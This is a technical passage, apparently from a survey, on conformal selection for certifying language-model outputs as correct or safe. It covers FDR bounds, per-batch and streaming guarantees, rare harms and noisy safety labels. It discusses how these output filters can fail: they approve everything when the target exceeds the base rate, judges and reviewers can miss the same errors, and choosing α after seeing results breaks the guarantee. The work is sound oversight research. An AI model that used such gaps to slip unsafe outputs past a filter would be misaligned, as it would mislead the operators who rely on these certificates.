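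The average error share stayed at or below the target throughout. Power, the share of right answers approved, varied by model. At a target of α = 5%, the procedure approved about half of LLaMA-2-13B-chat's right answers and almost none of OPT-13B's. When the target is lenient enough to approve everything, the error share equals the model's base rate of wrong answers. It levelled off at about 50% for OPT-13B but never exceeded 25% for LLaMA-2-13B-chat, so a filter has to remove many more of OPT-13B's wrong answers to reach 5%.

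Gui and colleagues also compared the procedure with a shortcut, in which the operator asks the model for the probability that its answer is true and accepts the answer if that probability is at least 1 − α. On TriviaQA the shortcut broke the error bound because the models were overconfident, and it also accepted fewer right answers than Conformal Alignment. On CoQA it failed at every target. The problem was treating the model's confidence as a probability. When Gui and colleagues gave the classifier this confidence as its only input and ran conformal selection on the result, the bound held, although the power was low. The most informative single inputs measured how many words the 20 answers had in common.

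The second task was writing reports on chest X-rays from the public MIMIC-CXR collection. Gui and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model to write the reports. They used an automatic labeller, CheXbert, to extract 14 findings from each report and from a radiologist's report on the same image. A report counted as aligned if at least 12 findings matched. The bound held here too over 500 repetitions, but power was lower than in question answering. The standard is lenient for medicine, since a report may be wrong about two findings and still count as aligned. Gui and colleagues note that CheXbert's scores can differ from human evaluation, and suggest repeating the test with human labels.

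A few hundred labelled examples are reportedly enough for good power. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the method must approve at least m/(α(n + 1)) outputs from a batch of m, or none. This minimum rises when there are fewer labelled examples.

| Labelled questions | Used for calibration | Fewest approvals possible out of 500, at α = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 323 |
| 500 | 150 | 67 |
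| 2,000 | 600 | 17 |

OPT-13B gets only about 250 of 500 questions right, so with 100 labelled questions the procedure would almost never approve anything, even with a perfect classifier. Larger batches don't help, because the minimum grows in proportion to m.

### Getting more approvals from the same labels

These results date from 2024, when both models were already at least a year old. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested newer reasoning models with Conformal Labeling, a method that selects machine-written labels or answers that need no human check. On the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems, with Qwen3-4B-Thinking and a 5% target, it accepted 95.27% of the correct answers, compared with 43.08% for the best of the other selection procedures tested.

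Conformal Labeling computes p-values using only the wrong answers in the calibration set. With these p-values, the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would hold the error share to π times α, where π is the share of the model's answers that are wrong and α is the target. If 5% of answers are wrong, a 5% target becomes 0.25%, which is much stricter than it needs to be. Huang and colleagues therefore divide α by an estimate of π, (n₀ + 1)/(n + 1), where n₀ is the number of wrong answers among the n in the calibration set. The n₀ + 1 cancels, which leaves Conformal Alignment's rule, apart from a random adjustment for ties. The large gain on MATH-500 is therefore over other rules, not over Conformal Alignment. It still shows that conformal selection can approve nearly everything worth approving when the model is accurate and its confidence is informative.

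Their analysis also shows that, with large samples, no score gives more power than the true probability that the answer is wrong, given all the information available to the judge. Any score that ranks outputs in the same order does equally well. Once the selection rule is fixed, an operator can gain power only from a better judge or more labels.

Both are hard to get, because Conformal Alignment uses most of its labels to train the judge and can't use those again for calibration. It also requires the operator to choose a judge before she sees the calibration scores. *Optimized Conformal Selection* (Bai and Jin, 2024) shows, in simulations and on real data, that running the selection with several judges and keeping the one that approves the most outputs badly breaks the bound. As with the operator who tried every threshold on her 153 labels, the winning judge is chosen partly because it was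 lucky on these calibration outputs, so they are no longer exchangeable with the new ones.

The OptCS method restores the bound by making the choice of judge symmetric. For each new output, it chooses a judge by a rule that would give the same result if that output changed places with any calibration output. Different new outputs may get different judges, so the plain Benjamini–Hochberg rule no longer applies, and OptCS calculates a separate p-value limit for each output. A second version trains the judge on all the labelled data. To preserve the symmetry, it must also train on the new outputs, and because their labels are unknown, it treats them all as unsafe.

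Bai and Jin repeated the chest X-ray test with 400 labelled reports and 100 new ones. Conformal Alignment split the 400 into 250 for training and 150 for calibration, while OptCS used all of them for training. OptCS had clearly higher power with each of three kinds of classifier and kept the error share within the target. The extra computation is modest for small classifiers: with 200 calibration reports and 500 new ones, refitting a random forest for every report took a few minutes. Refitting a large language model hundreds of times would be impractical, but an operator can leave the language model unchanged and refit only a small classifier on top of its scores. *ACS* (2025) also lets the operator update her model during selection, as long as the procedure controls what information she can use at each step.

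### Several safety criteria at once

A safety policy usually has several criteria. For example, an operator might want outputs that contain neither abuse nor private data. She could run one selection for each criterion at α = 5% and release only the outputs that both approve, but the unsafe share of the released outputs can exceed 5%. Suppose each selection approves 100 outputs, of which 5 violate its criterion, and 50 outputs are on both lists. If all ten violating outputs are among those 50, the unsafe share is 20%. This can happen because the selection for private data can remove many good outputs while keeping abusive ones that contain no private data.

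*Multi-Condition Conformal Selection* (Hao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in simulations where the desired outcome was a number between a lower and an upper limit. The table shows averages over 1,000 repetitions with a target of 30%.

| Method | Error share | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Select for each limit separately, keep the overlap | 37.7% | 94.0% |
| The same with a Bonferroni correction | 10.8% | 60.1% |
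| One selection for both limits | 28.7% | 97.6% |

The third row is their own method. It runs a single selection in which an outcome counts as bad if it violates either limit, and ranks each case by how far its predicted value is from the nearer limit. An operator could do much the same with a safety judge, labeling a calibration output unsafe if it violates any criterion and scoring each output by its lowest score on any criterion. The theorem of Jin and Candès covers this directly, since it allows any scoring rule fixed in advance. Hao and colleagues didn't test combining safety policies this way, so its power is unknown. The bound would also apply only to all violations combined. If nearly all of them were breaches of privacy, the approved outputs could meet a 5% target even if they included every abusive one.

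### Tests with safety labels

All the tests on model outputs described so far concern correctness. There seems to be no published test that uses conformal selection to approve a language model's outputs as safe and checks those approvals against human safety labels.

The closest experiment is a further one by Hao and colleagues, on two collections of text with toxicity scores. At a 30% target, the error share was 29% on both, and the power was 58% on one and 51% on the other. But their procedure selected moderately toxic texts so that human reviewers could concentrate on the doubtful cases. A wrong selection there wastes a reviewer's time rather than letting an unsafe output reach a user, as a wrong approval would.

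A conformal filter may limit wrongful flags instead of unsafe approvals. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), which filters phishing emails, bounds the fraction of legitimate emails flagged, 1 − s. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, calibration lowered that fraction from 4.0% to 0.8% but raised the share of phishing emails missed from 6.2% to 12.5%. If 2% of emails are phishing, the unsafe share of the emails let through rises from 0.13% to 0.26%.

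In their experiment, language models acting as judges used only 10 or 11 different values when asked for a score. Conformal selection needs a ranking, and with so few values, hundreds of outputs may be tied. Breaking the ties with random noise preserves the guarantee, but the operator then chooses among the tied outputs at random. A classifier that combines several signals, like the one Gui and colleagues trained, gives a finer ranking.

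The theorem applies to safety labels as well as correctness labels, because it assumes nothing about what the labels mean. The power figures may not carry over, however. Between a quarter and a half of the trivia answers were wrong, so 600 calibration answers included at least a hundred or so errors to rank new answers against. If only 1% of outputs are unsafe, 600 calibration outputs will include about six unsafe ones, and the operator could meet a 5% target by approving everything. The discussion of rare harms returns to this problem.

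## Does the guarantee hold for the batch in hand or only on average?

Conformal selection limits the FDR, which is the average FDP over calibration sets and batches. A batch with no approvals counts as zero in that average. Suppose the procedure approves nothing in 95 of 100 batches, and approves just one output, which is unsafe, in each of the other five. The FDP is 0 in 95 batches and 1 in five, so the FDR is 5% even though every approved output is unsafe. Traffic that is entirely unsafe produces roughly this pattern.

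Ordinary batches also differ from the average. In the last section's example, the operator had 999 labelled outputs and approved 120 of 200 new ones at a p-value limit of 3%. About 6 of those 120 were expected to be unsafe. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) gives a formula for the spread of such counts. If the limit stays at 3%, the number of unsafe approvals has a standard deviation of about 2.6. With 120 approvals, the FDP would exceed 5% about 39% of the time and would be 8.3% or more about one time in ten.

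Some of this spread comes from the calibration set, and that part doesn't average out if an operator uses the same set for every batch. With about one calibration set in ten, at least 6.2% of the outputs above this cut-off would be unsafe in the long run across all the batches that use that set.

### Leaving out the empty batches

The statistician John Storey proposed the positive false discovery rate (pFDR), which averages the FDP only over batches with at least one approval:

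pFDR = E[V/R | R > 0] = FDR / P(R > 0).

In the extreme case above, this is 5% divided by 5%, or 100%.

For a fixed approval rule and independent outputs from one source, the pFDR equals P(unsafe | approved), which is the unsafe share φ. *False discovery and false nondiscovery rates in single-step multiple testing procedures* derives this result of Storey's as a special case. *Posterior consistency of Dirichlet mixtures of beta densities* (2008) gives his formula for the pFDR, which is the Bayes' theorem formula for φ in different symbols.

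As Benjamini and Hochberg found, no procedure can keep the pFDR below a target on all traffic. But the operator can work out what her FDR target implies. If the procedure approves something in 80% of batches, an FDR of at most 5% means a pFDR of at most 6.25%. If it approves something in only 10% of batches, the pFDR could be 50%. (The 80% should strictly be an average over calibration sets as well, so a log based on one set gives only an estimate.)

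Storey also defined a figure for individual cases, the q-value. An output's q-value is the smallest pFDR of any rule that would approve it (*P-values, q-values and posterior probabilities for equivalence in genomics studies*, 2012). The q-value averages over everything that scores at least as well, so it is not the chance that this particular output is unsafe. *A frequentist local false discovery rate* (2025) gives an example in which the q-value systematically understates the chance that the null hypothesis is true.

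A bound on the false discovery rate (FDR) doesn't limit the chance that an output with one exact score is unsafe, which is called the local false discovery rate. In the batch of 200, with a target of 7%, the operator could approve 160 outputs, of which an estimated 10.6, or 6.6%, would be unsafe. But only an estimated 6 of those would be among the best 120, which leaves 4.6 among the other 40, or 11.5%.

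### Bounding the realised proportion

An FDR guarantee gives only a weak bound on the FDP of a single batch. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the FDP is at least x is at most the FDR divided by x. With an FDR of 5%, the operator can be 90% confident only that the FDP is below 50%.

A high-probability bound is a number that the FDP of this batch exceeds with probability at most δ. It limits the unsafe share of the outputs she is about to release, whereas the thresholds certified earlier with probability 1 − δ limited the unsafe share in the long run.

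Song and colleagues provide such a bound for every p-value limit at once. Let R(t) be the number of new outputs, out of m, whose p-value is at most t. With probability at least 1 − δ,

FDP(t) ≤ m G(t) / max(R(t), 1) for every t between 0 and 1.

The operator can count R(t). The function G(t) caps the fraction of the m outputs that are both unsafe and within the limit, and she finds it by simulation:

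1. Draw n + m random numbers, treat n of them as calibration scores and the rest as new scores, and compute the m p-values.
2. Plot the fraction of these p-values that are at most t, and measure how far the curve rises above its expected value, which is t.
3. Repeat this many times, and choose a G that at least a fraction 1 − δ of the simulated curves never cross.

The simulation needs no real data because exchangeability makes every ranking of the n + m outputs equally likely. If the operator knew the new labels, she could compute p-values that follow exactly the simulated distribution. The number of unsafe outputs within any limit never exceeds the number of these ideal p-values within it, so G works for any judge.

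The shape of G depends on how step 2 measures the rise. A plain maximum, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, makes G(t) equal t plus a constant. This leaves G needlessly far from the curves at small t, where most approvals happen and the curves vary little. Dividing the rise by √(t(1 − t)) before taking the maximum, as in the "higher criticism" statistic, brings G closer to the curves there. Song and colleagues mostly use a version that takes the maximum only over t from 0.01 to 0.99.

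The table shows the results of these options for the example with 120 approvals at a limit of 3%, with δ = 10%. The figures for the simultaneous bounds are rough large-sample calculations.

| Guarantee | Unsafe approvals | Share of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over batches and calibration sets | 6 | 5% |
| 90% bound at one limit, fixed beforehand | 9 | 7.5% |
| 90% bound at all limits, higher criticism | about 14 | about 12% |
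| 90% bound at all limits, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | about 22 | about 19% |

Song and colleagues tested the method on 30,060 drug–target pairs, where a false discovery is a selected pair that binds too weakly. At a nominal 90% level, the bound stayed above the true FDP at all thresholds in 92 of 100 runs, so taken over all thresholds it is barely looser than it has to be. At any single threshold, it is looser than a bound for that threshold alone would need to be, because it also has to hold at all the others. Song and colleagues acknowledge this for the threshold that the Benjamini–Hochberg rule picks.

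They also imitated an analyst who starts at α = 5% and raises it in steps of 5 points until the procedure selects at least 5% of the pairs. The true FDP exceeded the α at which she stopped, but the simultaneous bound still held. An operator who raises α because the first attempt approved too few outputs does the same thing as this analyst.

### Choosing α after seeing the batch

*Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (Zhu and Simeone, 2026) lets the operator choose α late without needing a simultaneous bound, by replacing p-values with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis. It is like the payout of a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bettor can't expect a profit.

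Their e-value for a new output compares its score S with the average score of the calibration outputs and itself:

E = S / [(S₁ + … + Sₙ + S)/(n + 1)].

Scores are positive, and a higher score means a safer output. But safe calibration outputs get a score of almost zero, so that only unsafe ones add to the average. If the new output is unsafe, its score is exchangeable with the others, so each of the n + 1 scores has the same expected share of the total. E therefore averages at most 1.

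The e-value version of the Benjamini–Hochberg rule approves the k outputs with the largest e-values if each of these e-values is at least m/(αk). To be among k = 120 approved outputs out of m = 200 at α = 5%, an output needs an e-value of at least 33. If 100 of the 999 outputs in the calibration set are unsafe, its score must be about three and a half times the average score of those unsafe outputs. The judge's scores therefore have to be well spread out, whereas conformal p-values depend only on the order of the scores. Zhu and Simeone get this spread in their experiments by raising the model's odds of a good outcome to the power of 3 or 50.

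The operator can also run the rule backwards. For each k she computes the level at which the rule would approve exactly the top k outputs, α̂ = m/(kE₍ₖ₎), where E₍ₖ₎ is the k-th largest e-value and α̂ is capped at 1. She then looks at the whole list and picks whichever combination of size and level she likes. The guarantee is

E[FDP / α̂] ≤ 1.

Every approved output has an e-value of at least m/(α̂k), so an unsafe approval with e-value E contributes at most α̂E/m to the FDP. Adding these contributions and dividing by α̂ shows that FDP/α̂ is at most the sum of the unsafe outputs' e-values divided by m. This bound doesn't contain α̂ or k, so it holds however she chose them, and its expected value is at most 1.

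The same argument would work for p-values only if the average of 1/p were at most 1, but that average is infinite for a uniformly distributed p-value. Conformal p-values can't fall below 1/(n + 1), so their average of 1/p is finite, but it can still be about 7.5 with 999 calibration outputs. An operator who chose α after seeing the data and still wanted this guarantee from p-values would have to report a level about 7.5 times the α she had used.

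The guarantee still holds only on average over batches. The ratio of the FDP to the level she reports averages at most 1. Zhu and Simeone say that the average reported level is therefore approximately an upper bound on the FDR, but this can fail when the level varies a lot. Suppose she reports 2% for half her batches, which contain no errors, and 20% for the other half, where 40% of approvals are unsafe. The ratio averages 1, as the theorem allows, but the FDR is 20% and the average reported level is 11%. Zhu and Simeone also prove that, with independent data, a single batch's FDP becomes very unlikely to exceed the reported level by any fixed margin as the calibration set and batch grow.

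Their experiments used simulated data and three real datasets, on recruitment, molecules and sensor readings, but no model outputs. On the recruitment and sensor data, they compared their e-value method with three alternatives. Reporting the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg level after choosing it late gave an average ratio of FDP to reported level above 1. A simultaneous bound of the kind Song and colleagues construct kept the ratio below 1 but was overly conservative, as was choosing the level on half of the calibration data and applying it with the other half. The e-value method came closest to 1, though the FDP exceeded the reported level in some runs. This method suits an operator who will judge many batches and wants the reported levels to hold on average, while someone with a single important batch would be better off with the looser simultaneous bound.

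### Outputs that arrive one at a time

A chatbot's outputs arrive one at a time. The operator could rerun conformal selection on everything received so far whenever a new output arrives, but this can withdraw earlier approvals. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with α = 10%. The first output has a p-value of 0.1, so the procedure approves it. The second has a p-value of 0.2. With two outputs, the procedure approves any only if the smaller p-value is at most 0.05 or the larger is at most 0.1, so it now approves neither.

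Withdrawing an approval does no harm in a review queue, since the output hasn't been released and can go to a human reviewer instead. It doesn't work for text that a user has already read. The FDR bound covers only the approvals that remain on the list, so an unsafe answer that was delivered and later withdrawn would not count as an error.

Liu and colleagues' own method never withdraws an approval. Its decisions can change only from "accept" to "reject", but these terms refer to the null hypothesis, so such a change turns a rejected output into an approved one. Each output receives a fixed weight γⱼ when it arrives, and the weights add up to at most 1. The method approves output j if its p-value is at most αkγⱼ, where k is the largest number of outputs that can meet this condition together. In the batch procedure, every weight is 1/m, which shrinks as more outputs arrive. Because Liu and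 colleagues' weights are fixed and k never falls, the limit for each output can only rise, so approvals stand and some rejected outputs are approved later.

Liu and colleagues prove that the false discovery rate (FDR) is at most α at every step if the data are exchangeable. On TriviaQA with LLaMA-2-13B-chat, they used 400 answers for calibration and judged a stream of 200. The average error share stayed below every target at each of the four points they checked. On a recruitment dataset with a 20% target, the method found about 80% of the suitable candidates by step 200, compared with about 10% for a Bonferroni-style rule.

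The weights have to shrink toward zero. In most of the experiments, each weight was 1% smaller than the one before. At α = 5%, with 300 of the first 500 outputs approved, the limit would be 15% for the first output and 0.1% for the 500th. Slower decay raises the limits for later outputs but lowers them for early ones.

Late approvals are useful when the outputs are draft reports in a queue, but not when someone is waiting for a chatbot's answer. A chat operator who ignores late approvals loses the guarantee. Suppose the method approves 40 outputs on arrival, 4 of them unsafe, and later approves another 40 that are all safe. The FDP is 4/80, or 5%, but it is 10% among the answers that users received.

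A chat service needs a procedure that makes a final decision on each output as it arrives. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) builds on the alpha-investing family of methods and mentions real-time screening of language-model outputs as a use. Each output gets its own p-value limit, and the operator chooses these limits so that their running total never exceeds a cap of α times the number of approvals so far (or α itself, before the first approval). Each test adds its limit to the total, and each approval after the first raises the cap by α.

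Their improved procedure uses labels that come in later. When a label shows that an output was safe, its limit no longer counts towards the total. Suppose α is 5% and the procedure has approved 100 of 200 outputs, each tested at a limit of 2.5%. The limits total 5, which is the maximum allowed. If labels then show that 90 of the approved outputs were safe, the total falls by 2.25, and the operator can use that amount to test new outputs. The labels may arrive after a delay, or only for approved outputs.

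For conformal p-values, this method controls the marginal FDR, which Lu and colleagues define as E[V]/E[max(R, 1)]. In the extreme case at the start of this section, this equals 0.05/1, or 5%, so it is no more informative than the FDR. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) uses the same name for the expected number of false positives divided by the expected number of rejections, without the minimum of 1 in the denominator, which would give 100% in that case. The two definitions agree on a long stream with many approvals.

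Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Selection for Hierarchical Streaming Data*, control the ordinary FDR for immediate decisions. They use e-values and allow for outputs that come from different groups, such as the customers of one service. Each new output gets one e-value from a comparison within its group and another from a comparison with other groups, and the average of the two is also a valid e-value. But their method requires the true label of each output before the next one arrives, and no chat service could supply labels that quickly.

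All of these guarantees for streams count errors from the start of the stream. If 100 of the first 10,000 approvals were unsafe and then the next 400 all were, the running FDP would be 500/10,400, or 4.8%, still within a 5% target. An operator who wants to know about today's approvals has to treat them as a separate batch.

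## What can be guaranteed when unsafe outputs are rare?

Most of the experiments described so far used target levels α of 5% or more. If only 1% of outputs are unsafe before filtering, a 5% target allows approved outputs to be unsafe five times as often as unfiltered ones.

### Targets that demand nothing of the judge

Suppose that 49 of 999 calibration outputs are unsafe and α is 5%. The largest possible conformal p-value, given to a new output that scores below all 49, is then 50/1,000, or 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule approves a whole batch when its largest p-value is at most α, so conformal selection approves every new output whatever its score, even if the judge scores outputs at random or in reverse.

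The guarantee still holds when unsafe outputs are rare. Yu, Wei and Jing (2026) remark in *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* that selecting everything trivially controls the FDR once the target reaches the error rate of the whole population.

When the share of unsafe outputs is already below the target α, a good judge makes no difference to conformal selection. If 1% of outputs are unsafe, a judge with a miss rate of 5% and a safe pass rate of 90% could lower φ, the share of unsafe outputs among those approved, to 0.056%. But conformal selection at α = 5% approves as many outputs as the target allows, which in this case is all of them, so φ stays at 1% and the miss rate is 100%. The procedure still controls the FDR at 5%.

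The target α must therefore be below the base rate π, and evaluations should report φ alongside π and β. The odds formula shows that lowering the unsafe share from 1% to 0.1% requires a judge whose β/s is at most about one tenth.

### How much a judge must reject

When α is below π, some outputs have to be rejected. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the minimum. Suppose a judge approves a fraction a of outputs and at most α of those are unsafe. Unsafe approvals then make up at most αa of all outputs, and unsafe rejections at most 1 − a, so π ≤ αa + (1 − a). Rearranging gives

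fraction rejected = 1 − a ≥ (π − α)/(1 − α).

This follows from arithmetic, so it holds for any method, judge or amount of calibration data. A judge that ranks every safe output above every unsafe one can reach the minimum. With yes-or-no labels, any rejections beyond the minimum are due to errors in the judge's ranking or to the caution that a finite sample requires.

Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, using six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks included answering questions and extracting names or fields from text. At targets of up to 20%, the most successful of three statistical bounds certified only 80 combinations. Certification was easiest where the models already met the target or came close. On a structured data extraction task with an average error of 3.3%, the bounds certified models without rejecting any outputs.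 None of the bounds certified anything on a question-answering dataset with an average error of 80%.

When unsafe outputs are rare, a perfect judge has to reject very few outputs. If 1% of all outputs are unsafe (π) and at most 0.1% of approved outputs may be unsafe (α), it has to reject only 0.9% of outputs. It is hard to show, from a limited number of labels, that an actual judge rejects the right ones.

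Kotte's other impossibility result applies when only released outputs are labelled and traffic can change in any way. Under those conditions, no procedure that releases any outputs can guarantee that it will meet its target at all times. Labelling only approved outputs, suggested earlier as a way to save labels, is sound only while new outputs keep coming from the same source.

### The labels that a small α requires

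To approve 90% of a batch at α = 0.1%, the operator needs a p-value of at most 0.09% at the cut-off. A conformal p-value based on n calibration outputs is never below 1/(n + 1), so the operator needs at least 1,111 calibration outputs, even if no unsafe one scores above the cut-off.

Meeting this condition depends partly on luck. Suppose 0.05% of all outputs are both unsafe and above the cut-off. The true unsafe share of approvals is then 0.056%, well within the target. The table shows how likely a calibration set is to stay within the limit.

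| Calibration outputs | Unsafe ones allowed above the cut-off | Chance of staying within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,111 | 0 | 57% |
| 3,333 | 2 | 77% |
| 11,111 | 9 | 94% |

With 1,111 calibration outputs, the operator approves nothing if one unsafe output is above the cut-off, because approving fewer outputs would require an even smaller p-value.

If 0.2% of outputs are unsafe, about 11% of random calibration sets of this size will contain no unsafe outputs by chance. The procedure then approves everything, and the unsafe share is 0.2%, twice the target. The FDR bound allows this because it holds only on average. Choosing α below π is therefore necessary for the judge to affect which outputs are approved, but it doesn't ensure that the judge will do so in a particular batch.

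### Adding unsafe examples

When π is 1%, a random sample of 1,000 outputs contains only about ten unsafe ones. A red team can supply a thousand more, but adding them to the calibration set would make about half of it unsafe, so it would no longer be exchangeable with traffic.

If the added examples score like the unsafe outputs in traffic, the bound stays valid, but the operator can approve far fewer outputs. For a judge with a 5% miss rate, outputs that are both unsafe and above the cut-off make up 0.05% of traffic but about 2.5% of the combined set, so the operator would approve nothing at α = 0.1%.

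The version of conformal selection that uses only unsafe calibration outputs doesn't solve the problem, because approving 90% of the batch would require at least 1,111 unsafe examples with none above the cut-off. It keeps the FDR at or below α times π, which here is a hundredth of the limit the operator asked for.

*Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* describes a better way to combine the two sources. The random sample supplies the base rate, and both sources supply unsafe scores. If B of the b random outputs are unsafe, the operator replaces α with

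α(b + 1)/(B + 1)

and calculates p-values from all the unsafe examples together. With b = 1,000 and B = 10, a target of 0.1% becomes 9.1%. To approve 90% of the batch, she then needs a p-value of at most 8.2%, so up to 81 of her 1,010 unsafe examples may score above the cut-off. A judge that misses 5% of them passes easily, although the 1,000 random labels alone could not have supported this selection.

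The method depends on red-team examples scoring like the unsafe outputs in traffic. In worst-case constructions, the FDR approaches 100% in large batches even though the share of new unsafe outputs that score differently is small, inversely proportional to the number of unsafe calibration examples. This can't happen when 1% of outputs are unsafe and the operator approves 90%, because at most 1.1% of approved outputs are then unsafe, but that is still eleven times the target. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* also gives a correction that makes pooling valid for any added examples, but proves that the corrected method never approves an output that the random sample alone would not, so the extra examples don't help without an assumption about how they score.

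### Sampling with known weights

An operator can also enrich the calibration set from her own traffic, by labelling suspicious-looking outputs more often than others. If she records the probability with which she sampled each output, she can undo the distortion. Each labelled output gets a weight w, proportional to one divided by that probability. The weighted p-value is

p = (w_new + total weight of unsafe calibration outputs that score at least as high) / (w_new + total weight of all calibration outputs).

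Jin and Candès developed this approach in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (2023). The weights may depend on anything visible before labelling, such as the topic or the judge's score, but not on the label, so the method doesn't cover red-team examples chosen because they are unsafe. The selection step also has to change, because weighted p-values may lack a form of positive dependence that the Benjamini–Hochberg rule relies on. Jin and Candès's replacement, weighted conformalized selection, has exact finite-sample control, according to *Almost Controlled* (2026), which studies the effects of applying the ordinary rule anyway.

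Weights restore validity, but they don't remove the need for ordinary labels. Suppose a keyword filter flags 2,000 of 100,000 outputs. The operator labels all of these, with weight 1, and a random 980 of the other 98,000, with weight 100. For a new output that the filter doesn't flag, the smallest possible p-value is 100/100,100, or about 0.1%. This is no better than with 1,000 random labels, and the operator still can't approve 90% of the batch at α = 0.1%. Labelling every flagged output does give a precise count of unsafe approvals among them, which helps if most of the harm is there, but each unsafe output found among the other 980 would count as 100.

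### Miss rates below anything observed

For some harms, the operator wants a very low miss rate, perhaps 0.01%, but has only 100 unsafe examples. Rank-based methods can't certify a rate that low, because their strictest threshold is the highest score among those examples. The operator can be only about 10% confident that this threshold has a miss rate below 0.1%, and about 1% confident that it is below 0.01%.

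Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026), in *Extreme Binary Classification*, place the threshold above every unsafe score seen so far. To decide how far above, they use extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample much as the central limit theorem describes averages. For many distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high level approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. In the simplest case this is an exponential distribution, and the method has three steps:

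1. Take the K highest of the N unsafe scores, where K is about √N.
2. Calculate their average excess over the next score down.
3. Set the threshold above the highest unsafe score by this average times log(K log K).

With 100 unsafe examples, K is 10 and the multiplier is about 3.1. If the ten highest scores exceed the eleventh by 0.02 on average, the threshold is 0.063 above the highest score. If a statistical test suggests that the scores have a finite upper limit, the method estimates that limit and uses it as the threshold.

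The theorem states that, with high probability, the miss rate falls faster than 1/N as N grows, but it gives no figure for a particular N. It assumes that unsafe scores are independent and continuous, that their upper tail is not heavy, and that the Pareto approximation becomes accurate quickly. The last assumption fails for the log-normal distribution, for example, and a language model that gives only ten or so different scores would violate the continuity assumption. Gruffaz and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are difficult, and sometimes impossible, to verify, and present the theory mainly as motivation for the algorithm.

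Their main experiments covered credit card fraud, corruption and two cancer screening datasets, with at most 492 positive cases each. They measured the number of correct negatives for each missed positive, and a version of the method had the best average rank on this measure. But a dataset with 492 positives can't confirm a miss rate far below 1 in 492, so the experiments don't test the extrapolation. An operator could use the method to choose a cautious threshold, but should not report the result as a certificate.

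The method is also sensitive to label noise. If one safe output is mislabelled as unsafe, its score can become the highest "unsafe" score and raise the threshold sharply. Gruffaz and colleagues tried replacing the maximum with a quantile, but this increased misses on clean data.

### When most unsafe labels are wrong

Label errors are a problem for every method in this section. Suppose that 0.1% of approved outputs are unsafe, and reviewers catch 90% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flag 1% of safe ones. They will flag

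0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 1.09%

of the approvals. The measured share is eleven times the true one, and only about 8% of the flagged outputs are really unsafe. Even if every approval were safe, the reviewers would flag 1%. No number of labels from these reviewers could certify a target of 0.5%.

Conformal selection has the same problem. Among 1,111 calibration outputs, these reviewers would wrongly flag about eleven safe ones, and a good judge would place most of those above the cut-off. At α = 0.1%, the limit is zero flagged outputs above the cut-off. *Denoised Conformal Alignment for Reliable Selection of Conditional Average Treatment Effect Predictions* (2026) proves that mislabelled calibration examples shift a p-value by at most their number divided by n + 1. Ten wrong labels among 999 can therefore shift it by one percentage point, which might be tolerable when the p-value limit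 is 3%, as in the earlier batch of 200. When the limit is 0.09%, one wrong label among 1,111 can shift the p-value by as much as the limit itself.

*Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) argues that conformal prediction is generally safe to use with noisy labels, because noise usually makes its prediction sets more cautious. Noise often makes conformal selection more cautious too, but when unsafe outputs are rare, the extra caution can mean approving nothing.

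Noise can also make the procedure too lenient. Yu, Wei and Jing simulated conformal selection with 1,000 calibration examples whose measured outcomes contained random error. When the errors made outcomes look better than they were, the FDR rose well above its target. When the errors made them look worse, the procedure lost much of its power. Even when the errors averaged zero, it lost more than 20% of its power. They propose a correction that models the noise, but it controls the FDR only in the limit of large samples.

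A safety judge's most dangerous errors are the ones reviewers also make. Suppose reviewers never flag a safe output and catch 90% of unsafe ones. If their misses were unrelated to the judge's, they would understate the unsafe share among approved outputs by only a tenth. But the judge misses only 5% of unsafe outputs, probably the subtle ones. If all of these are among the 10% that reviewers also miss, the measured unsafe share is zero, and the p-values do not reflect the error.

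False alarms are easier to fix. In the first example, a second reviewer could check only the flagged outputs, about 1,090 in every 100,000. If the second reviewer has the same error rates and makes independent mistakes, outputs flagged twice make up 0.09% of approvals, close to the true 0.1%. The second check requires few extra labels, but it raises the share of unsafe outputs missed from 10% to 19%.

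### Correcting for an imperfect labeller

If the labeller's error rates are known, the operator can adjust the target instead. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a language model as the labeller, to certify that a model's failure rate is below α. The same test would certify that φ is below α if it were applied to a random sample of approvals, with a second judge as the labeller.

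Let t be the fraction of unsafe outputs that the labeller flags and f the fraction of safe ones. If exactly α of the outputs are unsafe, the labeller flags a fraction

α′ = f + (t − f)α.

The operator estimates t and f from a small set that humans have also labelled. She then runs the labeller on a much larger set, and certifies the target if the flagged fraction is below α′ by a large enough margin. For a 5% chance of false certification, the margin is 1.645 times

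√[α′(1 − α′)/n + α²t(1 − t)/n₁ + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/n₀],

where n is the size of the large set, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of unsafe and safe outputs in the human-labelled set. The second and third terms allow for the uncertainty in t and f.

The third term causes the difficulty when harm is rare. Suppose the true unsafe share is 0.1%, the target is 0.2%, and the labeller has t = 90% and f = 1%. Then α′ is 1.178%, and the labeller flags 1.089%. The operator has to detect a gap of 0.089 percentage points, so she must know f very precisely. Even with unlimited machine labels, she would need about 35,000 human labels for an even chance of certifying the target. A Clopper–Pearson limit would give her roughly the same chance with about 5,500 human labels and no machine labels.

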